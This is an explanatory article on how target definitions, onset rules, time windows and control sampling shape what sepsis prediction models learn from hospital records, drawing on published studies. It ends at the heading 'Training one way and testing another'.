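# How the framing of the target and time window changes what a sepsis prediction model learns

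## From a hospital record to a training example

A sepsis prediction model is a computer program that uses data from a patient's electronic hospital record to score the risk that the patient will soon develop sepsis. Hospitals use such models to alert nurses and doctors. To build one, developers divide the records of past hospital stays into examples, label each example positive or negative, and use an algorithm to find what separates the two groups. They must decide what counts as sepsis, when the model gives a score, how far back its data reach, and how far ahead it predicts. These choices are the *framing* of the prediction problem, and different framings can produce quite different models from identical records.

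### Sepsis and the hours around it

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes it as an extreme immune reaction that can lead to shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* quotes the current formal definition, "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection." An international research group estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, according to the Global Sepsis Alliance's *New Global Estimates from The Lancet* (2025). Most hospital patients never get sepsis, though, and WHO estimates that about 15 in every 1,000 develop it as a complication of their care.

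Doctors try to start treating sepsis early, with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) recommend antimicrobials immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition, for patients with shock or with probable or definite sepsis. For patients with possible sepsis and no shock, they suggest a quick investigation, then treatment within three hours of the first suspicion if infection still seems likely. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for these time limits as very low. Evidence this weak is typical of the field, and Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026) note in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* that randomized trials support only a minority of the recommendations.

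Most of what doctors know about delay comes from observing patients who got antibiotics sooner or later. Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, studied 29,647 adults who arrived at Michigan hospitals with presumed bacterial sepsis. They counted antibiotics as timely if given within three hours of arrival to patients with low blood pressure, or within five hours to the others. After adjustment for severity, chronic illness and symptoms, 30-day mortality was 18.9% with timely antibiotics and 21.0% with delayed ones. Among patients with low blood pressure, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although an hour-by-hour analysis showed their mortality rising steeply over the first six hours. Patients who get late treatment may also differ in ways that adjustment can't account for. The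 study also measured the timing of antibiotics, not of alerts, and an alert can help only if it leads staff to treat a patient earlier than they otherwise would have.

### How alert systems run

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), one of two older scores common in this literature, grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, with higher numbers for worse function. European intensive care specialists published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* describes its recent successor, which keeps the six systems and the 0–4 grades but revises the thresholds.

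Nurses use an early warning score to convert routine vital signs into points, and the total determines how soon to measure again and whom to call. The British guideline body NICE lists the signs as heart rate, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure, level of consciousness, oxygen saturation and temperature. For NEWS2, the British version of the score, the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) sets the interval between observations at no more than 12 hours for a score of 0, 4 to 6 hours for a score of 1 to 4, and no more than 1 hour for a score of 5 or more. A ward patient's record therefore contains few measurements while the patient seems well, and more once someone has reason to worry.

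Hospital departments produce data at different rates. Intensive care monitors record almost constantly, while a new patient in the emergency department may have almost nothing on file for the first hour. A prediction model can use only the data recorded so far. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the prediction process in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. In their description, a timer or an event, such as a new laboratory result, triggers a request for a prediction. The record software then gathers the patient's data and sends them to the model, and the prediction comes back as an alert or a flag in the chart.

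Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software, reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1. At the four health systems in the study, the software computed a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for every emergency and admitted patient, and alerted staff when the score crossed a threshold. The researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because Epic had found those scores too erratic. The median patient still had between 11 and 93 scores, depending on the site. One patient can therefore trigger the same alert repeatedly, and hospitals can silence repeats for some hours after the first.

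### Building one sample

Staff and devices enter data at the bedside, engineers copy the data into large tables (one for measurements, say, and another for drugs), and researchers turn those tables into *samples* that an algorithm can use. Each sample represents one patient at one moment. It contains the patient's data up to that moment and a *label*, positive or negative, for the outcome the model should predict.

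An invented ward has sixteen patients. One develops sepsis, with *onset time* at hour 40 after admission. The other fifteen never do, and each stays 120 hours. The Danish study *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) established much of the vocabulary in this area. Its method would build a sample from this ward as follows.

The first step is to choose the *prediction time*, the moment at which the model gives its score. Suppose it is hour 30 of the septic patient's stay. The inputs come from the *observation window*, the period leading up to the prediction time. A 12-hour window covers hours 18 to 30. If the inputs include anything the staff learned after hour 30, the sample has what Albu and colleagues call a temporal leak. Such leaks are easy to create. Suppose a nurse draws blood at hour 29 and the laboratory returns the result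 at hour 31. If the table lists the result under the time of the draw, the training sample contains a number that nobody had at hour 30.

*Incorporating repeated measurements into prediction models in the critical care setting* (Plate, van de Leur and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes static observation windows, such as the first 24 hours in intensive care, which are used for a single prediction, from dynamic windows, which are used for repeated predictions. A dynamic window can slide, for example by always covering the last six hours, or grow to include everything since admission. Of the 29 intensive care studies in the review that used repeated measurements of several variables, 9 used static windows and 20 used dynamic ones.

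The *prediction window* is the period after the prediction time in which onset makes the sample positive. Many papers call its length the horizon. If this window is also 12 hours long, it covers hours 30 to 42, so onset at hour 40 makes the label positive. If the prediction time were hour 24 instead, the window would end at hour 36, and the sample from the same patient, 16 hours before onset, would be negative.

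Some designers put a gap, called the *lead window*, between the prediction time and the start of the prediction window to give staff time to act. A 6-hour lead window moves the hour-24 sample's prediction window to hours 30 to 42, which changes its label to positive while its inputs stay the same. For the hour-36 sample, the prediction window becomes hours 42 to 54, and onset falls in the gap. The designer has to either label that sample negative, even though the patient becomes septic four hours later, or discard it.

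These parts can specify most of the questions that a sepsis model might answer. "Will this patient develop sepsis within the next 12 hours?" has a 12-hour prediction window and no lead window. "Will it happen between 8 and 12 hours from now?" has an 8-hour lead window and a 4-hour prediction window. "Will it happen at any time during this admission?" has a prediction window that runs until discharge, so its length varies by patient and is unknown in advance.

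### From one sample to many

A model that scores patients repeatedly also needs a *window shift*, the time between one prediction and the next for the same patient. In the invented ward, the shift is 6 hours, the observation and prediction windows are each 12 hours long, and there is no lead window. For a patient without sepsis, the first prediction with a full observation window is at hour 12 and the last with a full prediction window is at hour 108, which gives 17 samples. The septic patient supplies five, at hours 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36, if sampling stops at onset. A developer could instead take one sample per stay. The 17 samples contain less than 17 times as much information as one sample, because each observation window shares half its hours with the next.

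A developer who takes a single sample from each stay must decide when in the stay to take it. Under *left alignment*, the developer counts forward from an event that staff know about when it happens, such as admission. A model that scores every patient 24 hours after admission is left-aligned, and a hospital can run it exactly as its developers trained it. Under *right alignment*, the developer counts backwards from the outcome. Twelve hours before onset is hour 28 for the septic patient, but nobody on the ward could have known at hour 28 that onset was twelve hours away. The fifteen other patients have no onset, so the developer has to use the end of the stay or make up a time.

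### Measuring a model

Four measures recur in the experiments. The *AUROC*, which Plate and colleagues call the c-statistic, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive sample a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so doubling all of a model's predicted risks would not change it.

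*Positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the alert threshold the hospital sets. A lower threshold increases *sensitivity*, the share of true cases caught, but usually causes more false alarms. If PPV is 0.10, nurses answer ten alerts for every correct one.

The *AUPRC* summarizes that trade-off over all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision (another name for PPV) against sensitivity. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positives in the data, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing that share. For example, an AUPRC of 0.10 is very poor if half the samples are positive but very good if only one in a thousand is.

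*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among samples to which a well-calibrated model assigns a 40% risk, about 40% turn out positive. Lauritsen and colleagues cite a study of dementia models in which only 10% of the samples assigned a 40% risk were positive. Such a model may still rank people correctly, but a doctor who relied on its percentages would greatly overestimate their risk.

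### Two ways in which framing changes the data

Write x for the inputs of a sample and y for its label, 1 if positive and 0 if negative. A set of samples then has two ingredients. One is P(y), the share of positives and negatives, or *class balance*. The other is P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each group: what positives look like, and what negatives look like. Bayes' rule joins them into the odds that a sample with inputs x is positive:

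P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

Suppose an alarm fires for 60% of positive samples and 5% of negative ones, a ratio of 12. With one positive for every 150 negatives, the odds that an alarm is correct are 12/150, which is a PPV of about 7%. If the developer randomly deletes nine in ten negatives, there is one positive for every 15 negatives, the odds rise to 12/15, and PPV rises to 44%. The alarm is no better, because it still fires for 60% of positives and 5% of negatives, and the AUROC is the same apart from chance. Only P(y) has changed, which changes PPV, AUPRC and calibration. A developer who knows the ratio of negatives to positives before and after the deletion can correct the predicted odds with a single multiplication, though an algorithm that trains on very few positives may also learn less well.

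Changes in P(x|y) can't be corrected this way. If the developer takes positives one hour before onset instead of twelve, many of those patients already have a fever and a racing pulse, and the 60% will probably rise. If the developer keeps negatives only from patients a nurse was already worried about, the negatives look sicker and the 5% probably rises too. The algorithm is now separating different groups of patients, so it may learn different signals, and the AUROC may rise or fall.

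Most framing choices change both the proportion of positives, P(y=1), and the makeup of the positive or negative group. When the invented ward goes from one sample per stay to one every 6 hours, negatives increase much faster than positives, so P(y=1) falls. The new negatives also include hours 12, 18 and 24 of the septic patient's own stay. A framing that takes a single sample 12 hours before onset never counts those hours as negative.

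## What counts as sepsis and when it begins

The septic patient on the invented ward had an onset time of hour 40. No monitor or laboratory machine records onset, so developers work it out afterwards from the patient's record, nearly always with a fixed rule. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) cites an overview of 22 sepsis prediction studies, 21 of which took their labels from the rules of a consensus definition. Many models now use Sepsis-3, the 2016 international definition, or a variant of it.

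### Running Sepsis-3 as a program

Hospital records have no field for the "dysregulated host response" of the formal definition, so programmers use two stand-ins.

A patient counts as a case if the record shows both stand-ins for sepsis, suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. To identify suspected infection, the program searches for antibiotics and a culture, a sample of blood or other fluid in which the laboratory tries to grow bacteria. If the culture came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours. If the antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. The earlier event sets the time of suspected infection, and the rise in the SOFA score must occur between 48 hours before that time and 24 hours after it.

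The program then has to assign an onset time, and published versions do this differently. Suppose the septic patient arrives with normal organ function. At hour 28, creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, has risen from 0.9 to 1.5 mg/dl, which adds one SOFA point. At hour 34, bilirubin, which the liver clears, also reaches 1.5 mg/dl, adding a second point. A doctor takes a blood culture at hour 40 and starts antibiotics at hour 43. Every 6 hours from hour 12 until onset, the model predicts whether sepsis will begin within the next 12 hours.

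| Rule for onset | Onset (hour) | Negative samples (hour) | Positive samples (hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected infection | 40 | 12, 18, 24 | 30, 36 |
| SOFA rise | 34 | 12, 18 | 24, 30 |
| Later of the two | 40 | 12, 18, 24 | 30, 36 |
| Earlier of the two | 34 | 12, 18 | 24, 30 |
| Start of antibiotics | 43 | 12, 18, 24, 30 | 36, 42 |

The sample at hour 24 is positive under some rules and negative under others, and the one at hour 36 is excluded if onset is at hour 34. The onset rule also changes what the model has to predict. Under the "later of the two" rule, the inputs at hour 36 already contain the whole SOFA rise, so the model only has to predict that a doctor will take a culture. If the doctor instead suspects infection before the patient's organ function worsens, the same rule means the model has to predict laboratory results.

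Ward staff could not have known any of these times as they happened. At hour 41 the patient had a culture but no antibiotics yet, so was not yet a case. The SOFA rise is also a late sign of organ injury. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that creatinine can lag a fall in kidney function by hours to days. And if nobody had ordered a bilirubin test until hour 40, the rise would have been recorded at hour 40.

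Smaller coding decisions determine which patients count as cases. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) uses the "earlier of the two" rule, but searches for the SOFA rise only from 24 hours before suspicion to 12 hours after, and requires both points to fall within 24 hours of each other. A patient whose score rose 30 hours before the culture is a case under the wider search but not under this one. Some databases lack culture data. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* had no microbiology data and adjusted the definition, which may have made it less specific.

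The handling of missing values can matter even more. Few patients have all six organ systems measured at any given hour. Rosnati and Fortuin (2019), in *MGP-AttTCN*, counted an unmeasured organ as healthy and found 7,936 septic patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. An earlier group had left the total score blank whenever a component was missing, and its labels gave 1,797. Rosnati and Fortuin defend their choice by arguing that doctors usually measure what they expect to be abnormal. They also suspect that their extra cases are harder to predict, because nobody may have thought of sepsis in these patients yet. If so, leaving the score blank excluded many of the patients for whom an alert would be most useful.

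### Surveillance, quality measures and billing

American hospitals work with several other definitions. One is the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to count cases for surveillance. It requires a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (fewer if the patient dies first), and a marked sign of organ failure within two days of the culture, such as a doubling of creatinine or the start of mechanical ventilation. The invented patient's creatinine rose by only two thirds, so the patient has sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under the CDC's definition. The CDC's definition records onset as a calendar day, which is adequate for counting cases but too coarse for a 12-hour prediction window.

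The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses the SEP-1 measure to judge whether hospitals treat severe sepsis on time. The SEP-1 clock starts when a clinician documents severe sepsis, or when three criteria are met within six hours of each other: a documented suspicion of infection, organ dysfunction, and at least two of four signs of inflammation (abnormal temperature, fast heart rate, fast breathing, abnormal white cell count). Without a documented diagnosis, the clock starts only when the last of the three criteria is met, so a missing laboratory test can delay it. SEP-1 counts creatinine as a sign of organ dysfunction only above 2.0 mg/dl, so the invented patient would qualify only if a clinician documented severe sepsis.

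Coders assign billing codes after discharge. A code for sepsis shows that someone recorded the diagnosis during the stay, but it doesn't give the day or hour of onset, so a developer who wants a prediction window has to get the onset time from another source.

These definitions pick out different patients. In 65,241 adult intensive care stays in Boston, the overlap between clinical definitions and an administrative version of SEP-1 averaged only about 32%, measured as the stays both counted as sepsis divided by the stays either counted. In data from many hospitals, the overlap was about 20%. Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, call the outcome label "a methodological artifact in its own right." Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that a model's discrimination, precision and lead time varied considerably with the definition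 of sepsis. Two published AUROCs may therefore differ because the researchers counted different patients, even if the models are equally good.

### Clinicians' decisions inside the label

Write C for the pairing of a culture with antibiotics, and S for the SOFA rise around it. A Sepsis-3 label is positive only if both occur in the right period, so for a sample with inputs x:

P(y=1|x) = P(C|x) × P(S|C, x)

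The first factor is how likely clinicians are to culture and treat the patient. Suppose two patients have identical vital signs and blood results. One has a cautious doctor who orders a culture and antibiotics, and the other has a doctor who prefers to wait. Only the first patient gets a positive label. An algorithm trained on thousands of such pairs partly learns which patients that hospital's doctors tend to culture and treat.

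Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, labeled data from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. They used a version of Sepsis-3 that requires a SOFA score of at least 2 in the past 24 hours instead of a rise in the score. Of 28,122 observations with suspected or verified infection, only 522 had a score below 2. About 98% therefore met the SOFA condition, and the label was almost equivalent to having been cultured and treated. On an ordinary ward, where most patients have working organs, the SOFA condition probably does more to separate cases from the rest.

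A rule that used culture results instead of orders would depend less on the doctor's suspicion, but it would miss many patients. In one pediatric study that Ganatra and colleagues review, 67% of the sepsis cases had negative cultures.

Some models also take treatment orders as inputs. A developer can remove those inputs, but the label stays the same. As Yang and colleagues argue, clinical judgment also enters through the definition and timing of the outcome, so a model with purely physiological inputs may still be predicting a clinician's response.

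### Predicting a formula from its own ingredients

SOFA is calculated from variables that most sepsis models also take as inputs. The liver score, for example, depends only on bilirubin: up to 1.2 mg/dl scores 0, up to 1.9 scores 1, and so on to 4. A model given bilirubin can reproduce this score by learning the thresholds, without learning anything else about the liver.

Hagmann and colleagues tested for this with generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, so a researcher can see what each one contributes. Four blood measurements other than bilirubin explained 26% of the variation in the liver grade. Adding bilirubin raised the fit to 100%. The bilirubin curve had steps at the official thresholds, and the other four curves went flat. When they repeated the test on the whole Sepsis-3 label, adding "suspected infection" to the inputs raised the fit from 6% to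 98%.

Hagmann and colleagues also trained a neural network on 43 inputs to predict the liver grade, and it reached 97% accuracy on test data. When they withheld bilirubin from the trained network, it predicted grade 0 for 99.7% of the samples and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the same as always guessing 0. They blame the circular label, which the network could predict without learning other patterns. But a second network, trained without bilirubin, also reached only 76%, so the other inputs may have held little information about the liver grade, at least as measured by accuracy.

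These experiments compare inputs and labels from the same moment, which is the worst case. When a model predicts ahead, the label can't be computed so directly from its inputs. The invented patient's bilirubin at hour 30 does not determine the value at hour 34, and a failing kidney is a legitimate reason to expect further deterioration. Still, the hour-30 sample already contains one of the two SOFA points that the label requires. The closer a sample is to onset, the more of the formula is already complete in the inputs. A high AUROC on samples near onset may therefore reflect little more than a running SOFA total, which a hospital can compute without machine learning.

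### When clinicians would start treatment

Even a model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset perfectly might prompt treatment at the wrong time. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three American medical centers, who read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis and chose when to start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A related analysis of the survey put the treatment threshold at a 69% estimated probability of infection, though it varied widely with how ill the patient was. These clinicians were apparently willing to treat a probable infection before the patient's record met the full Sepsis-3 criteria.

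The PhysioNet 2019 challenge was a public competition whose dataset many researchers still use. As *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes, its labels turn positive six hours before onset. If onset is at hour 40, the label turns positive at hour 34, but the average respondent would have started antibiotics at hour 33. A model that reproduced these labels exactly would give a low score at hour 33, when clinicians wanted to treat, and staff who trusted the score might wait. Weissman and colleagues warn that using predictions of Sepsis-3 onset to prompt treatment could lead to delayed and inappropriate recommendations. The challenge labels also stay positive after onset, so a model is also credited for recognizing patients who already meet the definition.

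The survey included only eight cases, and all eight patients had sepsis, so it can't show how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to similar patients who turned out to have something else. An unnecessary dose also harms nobody in a survey. Records of real treatment are consistent with the survey, though. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarizes a hospital cohort in which indicators of treatment preceded the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of cases.

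A model can instead predict the treatment decision itself. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* describes a model that uses three routine bedside measurements to predict, four hours ahead, when the attending physician will start antibiotics. This target has a clear time and a clear connection to an action. But using it means treating current practice as correct, so the model learns from antibiotics given late or unnecessarily as well as those given appropriately.

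### Asking physicians

The Mannheim unit tried to get labels that did not depend on the SOFA formula. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, had senior intensivists complete a tablet questionnaire every day for every patient in the 22-bed unit, and told them to rely on their own judgment rather than apply the guidelines strictly. After about a year, they had labels for 620 patients, 200 of them with sepsis.

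A second intensivist independently rated 127 patients, and the two physicians agreed almost perfectly on who had sepsis (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). When the researchers ran the Sepsis-3 rule on the same patients' records and compared the results day by day, the rule agreed only weakly with the physicians (Cohen's kappa of 0.34, on a similar scale). This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the computed label as the truth, although the comparison comes from a single surgical unit.

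Bedside labels take up senior doctors' time every day and accumulate slowly, and a rating made once a day can't place onset at a particular hour. *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* (Schamoni, Hagmann and Riezler, 2022) still describes expert labels as difficult to obtain. The ratings also come from the people treating the patient, so a model that predicts them is predicting what those people will think. A hospital with a dedicated sepsis team can extend the labelling to all its wards, but few hospitals have such a team available. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* (Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues, 2026) used one in Palma de Mallorca, which validated cases as they arose.

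Physicians can instead review records after discharge, but they may disagree much more than the Mannheim intensivists did. Rhee, Kadri and Danner (2016, *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*) gave intensivists written cases and found substantial variation in their diagnoses. One patient had pneumonia, heart failure, respiratory failure and shock. Among the respondents who rejected severe sepsis or septic shock for this patient, 23 saw organ dysfunction but no infection, and 16 saw both but did not think the infection was the cause. The Sepsis-3 program does not assess cause, since it only checks that two events fall close together in time. Mannheim's raters worked in one unit and could examine the patient, which may explain much of their better agreement.

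Reviewers with the full chart also know the outcome, which may influence how they interpret the early hours. Yang and colleagues propose a stricter procedure in which reviewers see only the information available at a given hour, do not know the outcome, and judge patients who later deteriorated mixed in with patients who did not. If reviewers find no meaningful change at hour 30 and a clear one at hour 36, the change became recognizable between those hours. Since each patient needs several separate readings, Yang and colleagues suggest limiting manual review to a validation sample. This sample helps to test a model but won't provide the many thousands of labels needed to train one.

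### Labels from a language model

A language model can read notes far faster than a physician. Researchers in Boston used one to list the signs of illness that over 93,000 patients had on arrival, based on their admission notes. Compared with physicians' reading of the notes, the model had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a PPV of 68.4%, according to CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis*.

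Timing is harder to recover from text than diagnosis. Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2026) write in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* that discharge summaries may be the most complete account of a hospital stay, but that clinicians finalize them after the stay ends. Their system uses language models to attach a time to each finding in published case reports. Without a step like this, a summary may establish that a patient had sepsis but not the hour it began.

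The same difficulty affects STRIDE, a machine learning framework described in a September 2026 medRxiv preprint. Yesil Science's *AI spots sepsis early using less data* (2026) reports that the study covered 356,610 encounters at seven hospitals. The developers had a language model read discharge summaries to correct labels from billing codes. They trained models with observation windows of 8, 24 and 48 hours, then tested them on a separate group of patients whose diagnoses physicians had reviewed.

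The 8-hour model matched or beat the ones with longer windows. Its AUROC was 0.960 in the development data and 0.878 against the physicians' diagnoses. Differences between the patients may explain some of that drop. The labels may also contribute, if the model had learned when doctors write "sepsis" in a summary as well as the signs of sepsis itself. At 80% sensitivity, its specificity was 78.2%. If 50 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, it would catch 40 of them and raise about 207 false alarms, for a PPV of 16%.

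Yesil Science presents this as early detection, but doesn't say when sepsis began or how long after the observation window it began. The reported results therefore support the claim that STRIDE can identify hospital stays with sepsis from a few hours of data, but not that it predicts sepsis before it begins. Many patients with sepsis already have it when they arrive, and if the 8 hours start at arrival, their data would include the fever, the low blood pressure and perhaps the first antibiotics. That would explain why 40 more hours of data added so little. To measure prediction, the developers would have to assign each case an onset time, remove the patients whose sepsis began before the window ended, and report the AUROC for the rest.

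## Fixed time to onset: sampling backwards from the outcome

Once every septic patient has an onset time, a developer can build a training set by taking one sample from each stay, a set number of hours before onset. Lauritsen and colleagues call this framing *fixed time to onset* and compared it with three others on the same Danish records. This framing was close to standard for years. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 intensive care studies. In 19, the researchers trained the model on records that ended at or before a known onset, then tested how well it did a given number of hours before onset.

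On the invented ward, the developer takes the septic patient's only sample from hour 28, 12 hours before onset, and labels it positive. The developer then makes up an onset time for each of the other fifteen patients, whom this literature calls controls, takes a sample from 12 hours before it and labels that sample negative. This gives 1 positive and 15 negatives, so random guessing would score an AUPRC of about 0.06.

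Many developers then change the ratio of septic patients to controls by discarding controls. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* kept 300 of each. Partly for this reason, the share of septic patients ranged from 3.3% to 63.6% across the studies in the review.

### Inventing an onset

Suppose the septic patient goes home at hour 200 and the controls go home at hour 120, as before. The table shows where four common methods place the controls' samples. The septic patient's sample is always at hour 28.

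| Method | Invented onset (hour) | Prediction time (hour) | What may give the controls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last record | 120 | 108 | They are well enough to go home |
| Random time | 24 to 120, average 72 | 12 to 108, average 60 | They have usually been in hospital longer |
| Same fraction of the stay | 24 | 12 | They have been in hospital for less time |
| Same time since admission | 40 | 28 | Nothing in the timing |

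The last record is the easiest to use, but the model then has to distinguish one patient who is falling ill from fifteen who have recovered. Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues rejected this task as "too easy" in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (2017). They had used it in an earlier version of their study, and Moor and colleagues note that performance dropped drastically when Futoma's group stopped using it.

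In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, researchers in Berlin measured how the choice of onset time for controls affects the AUROC. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston intensive care database, and scored each test patient once, six hours before onset. At first they set the controls' onset at the last record, or at day seven if that came sooner. When they instead gave controls onset times taken from septic patients, the same model's AUROC fell by 0.14. The model's risk scores for controls declined towards discharge, so samples taken late in their stay had been easy to rank below the septic ones. On Berlin patients, the switch made almost no difference at six hours. Fixed-time testing gave an AUROC of 0.61 there, lower than the 0.67 the same model reached when the researchers scored patients every hour.

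A random time avoids the hours before discharge but often comes too late in the stay. In the Boston data that Rosnati and Fortuin used, half the septic patients developed sepsis within 3.4 hours of entering intensive care, while random times are spread over the whole stay. A model could therefore do well by learning how long each patient has been in intensive care. Removing time since admission from the inputs may not help, because the model can still infer it from the length of the record or the number of blood tests. Researchers from six studies told Moor and colleagues how they had chosen control times, and four of those studies had used random ones.

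Futoma and colleagues placed each control's onset at the same fraction of the stay as the matched septic patient's onset. But patients with sepsis tend to stay much longer. Schefzik, Hahn and Schneider-Lindner (2023), in *Dissecting contributions of individual systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria*, studied 415 severely injured patients in Mannheim. Those who developed sepsis spent an average of 25.4 days in intensive care, and the others 8.5. With stays of those lengths, an onset a quarter of the way through would fall on about day six for a septic patient and day two for a control. Futoma and colleagues reduced this problem by matching each septic patient with four controls whose stays were of similar length.

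Rosnati and Fortuin instead cut each control's record to the length of a septic patient's, measured from admission. This removes the difference in timing, but a control who went home at hour 36 can't be paired with a patient whose sepsis began at hour 40, so the matching may exclude patients who recovered quickly. The model also can't learn that sepsis is more common at some points in a stay than at others, which would be useful on a ward.

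Readers often can't tell which of these methods produced a published AUROC. Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 gave no details, although two of these scored patients continuously and so didn't need to invent onsets. Ganatra and colleagues, who reviewed more recent pediatric models, regard an explicitly stated and justified time zero as a consistent mark of a good study.

### Exactly twelve hours from sepsis

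Write T for the number of hours until a patient's sepsis begins, with T = ∞ for patients who never develop it. The fixed-time training set contains patients at T = 12 and patients at T = ∞, so the algorithm learns how much more likely the inputs x are in the first group than in the second:

P(x | T = 12) / P(x | T = ∞)

A nurse who wants to know whether sepsis will begin within 12 hours needs a different ratio:

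P(x | T ≤ 12) / P(x | T > 12)

The nurse's patients include some who are two hours from onset and some who will become septic tomorrow, but the training set includes neither group. The model's score would help only a nurse who already knew that a patient would either develop sepsis in exactly 12 hours or never develop it, which staff can't know.

Developers sometimes give a model information that is available only in hindsight. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) point to an intensive care sepsis model that took length of stay as an input. They read this as a clear sign that its developers had worked backwards from the outcome, since the final length of stay is unknown until the patient leaves.

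With only one sample per patient, the model also depends on how each patient happened to look at the chosen time before onset. The septic patient's creatinine result rose at hour 28, so the ward's only positive sample shows impaired kidney function. If the developer had counted back 13 hours, the same patient's positive sample would have shown normal kidney function. Real training sets average over many patients, but they still don't show how the illness looked at any other time, such as a day earlier.

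The training data also contains few of the controls' difficult hours. Suppose a control has a fever from hour 50 to hour 62 after an operation, then recovers. If the developer picks a random prediction time between hours 12 and 108, the 12-hour observation window has a one in four chance of overlapping the fever. An alert system that scores patients around the clock will score this patient during the fever and may raise a false alarm.

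Some developers exclude such periods on purpose. *Machine learning models for early sepsis recognition* (2019), a study of newborns in intensive care, used the septic babies' data from 48 to 4 hours before doctors evaluated them for sepsis. It accepted a control period only if the baby had no sepsis evaluation within ten days, and it left out the last ten days before any death. These rules make it less likely that a negative sample contains an undetected infection. They also exclude from the controls babies whom doctors had just evaluated for sepsis and found healthy, who are among those an alert system most needs to classify correctly.

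Sampling backwards also excludes patients who become septic soon after arrival, because the developer can't count back 12 hours from an onset at hour 8. In the vital signs study, 1,593 intensive care patients met the definition of sepsis, but only 401 had entered the unit at least 12 hours before they received antibiotics.

### Temporal bias

*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. A case-control study compares people who had an outcome with people who did not. Temporal bias arises when researchers observe the cases at moments that don't represent the whole path from health to disease, which can happen even when they choose the patients perfectly.

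Yuan and colleagues give the discovery of Lyme disease as an example. The disease starts with a tick bite, followed by a ring-shaped rash and later arthritis. In 1976, researchers began with patients who already had arthritis and looked back. They recognized the rash as a warning sign but missed the bite, which lay further in the past. A doctor who relied on their findings would have sent home a patient with a fresh bite.

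Signals usually separate cases from controls better as the outcome approaches, so sampling close to the outcome exaggerates their value. Yuan and colleagues tried to estimate the size of this effect for lipoprotein(a), a blood protein associated with heart attacks. A large international study had measured it in patients only after their heart attacks. Yuan and colleagues simulated gradual rises from a healthy level and sampled each patient at a random point during the rise. The association shrank to between 17% and 64% of its original size, depending on the path they assumed. These figures suggest how large the bias could be, but they can't correct the original result because nobody had measured the real paths.

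The length of the look-back can also matter. Using diet surveys from nearly 100,000 nurses, Yuan and colleagues simulated studies of olive oil and heart attacks. Olive oil appeared protective when they counted back one year from the heart attack, but only 41% of the simulated studies found a statistically significant association when they counted back two years. This bias does not affect inputs that never change, such as a patient's genes, but sepsis models rely mostly on pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, which can change within hours.

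### Training one way and testing another

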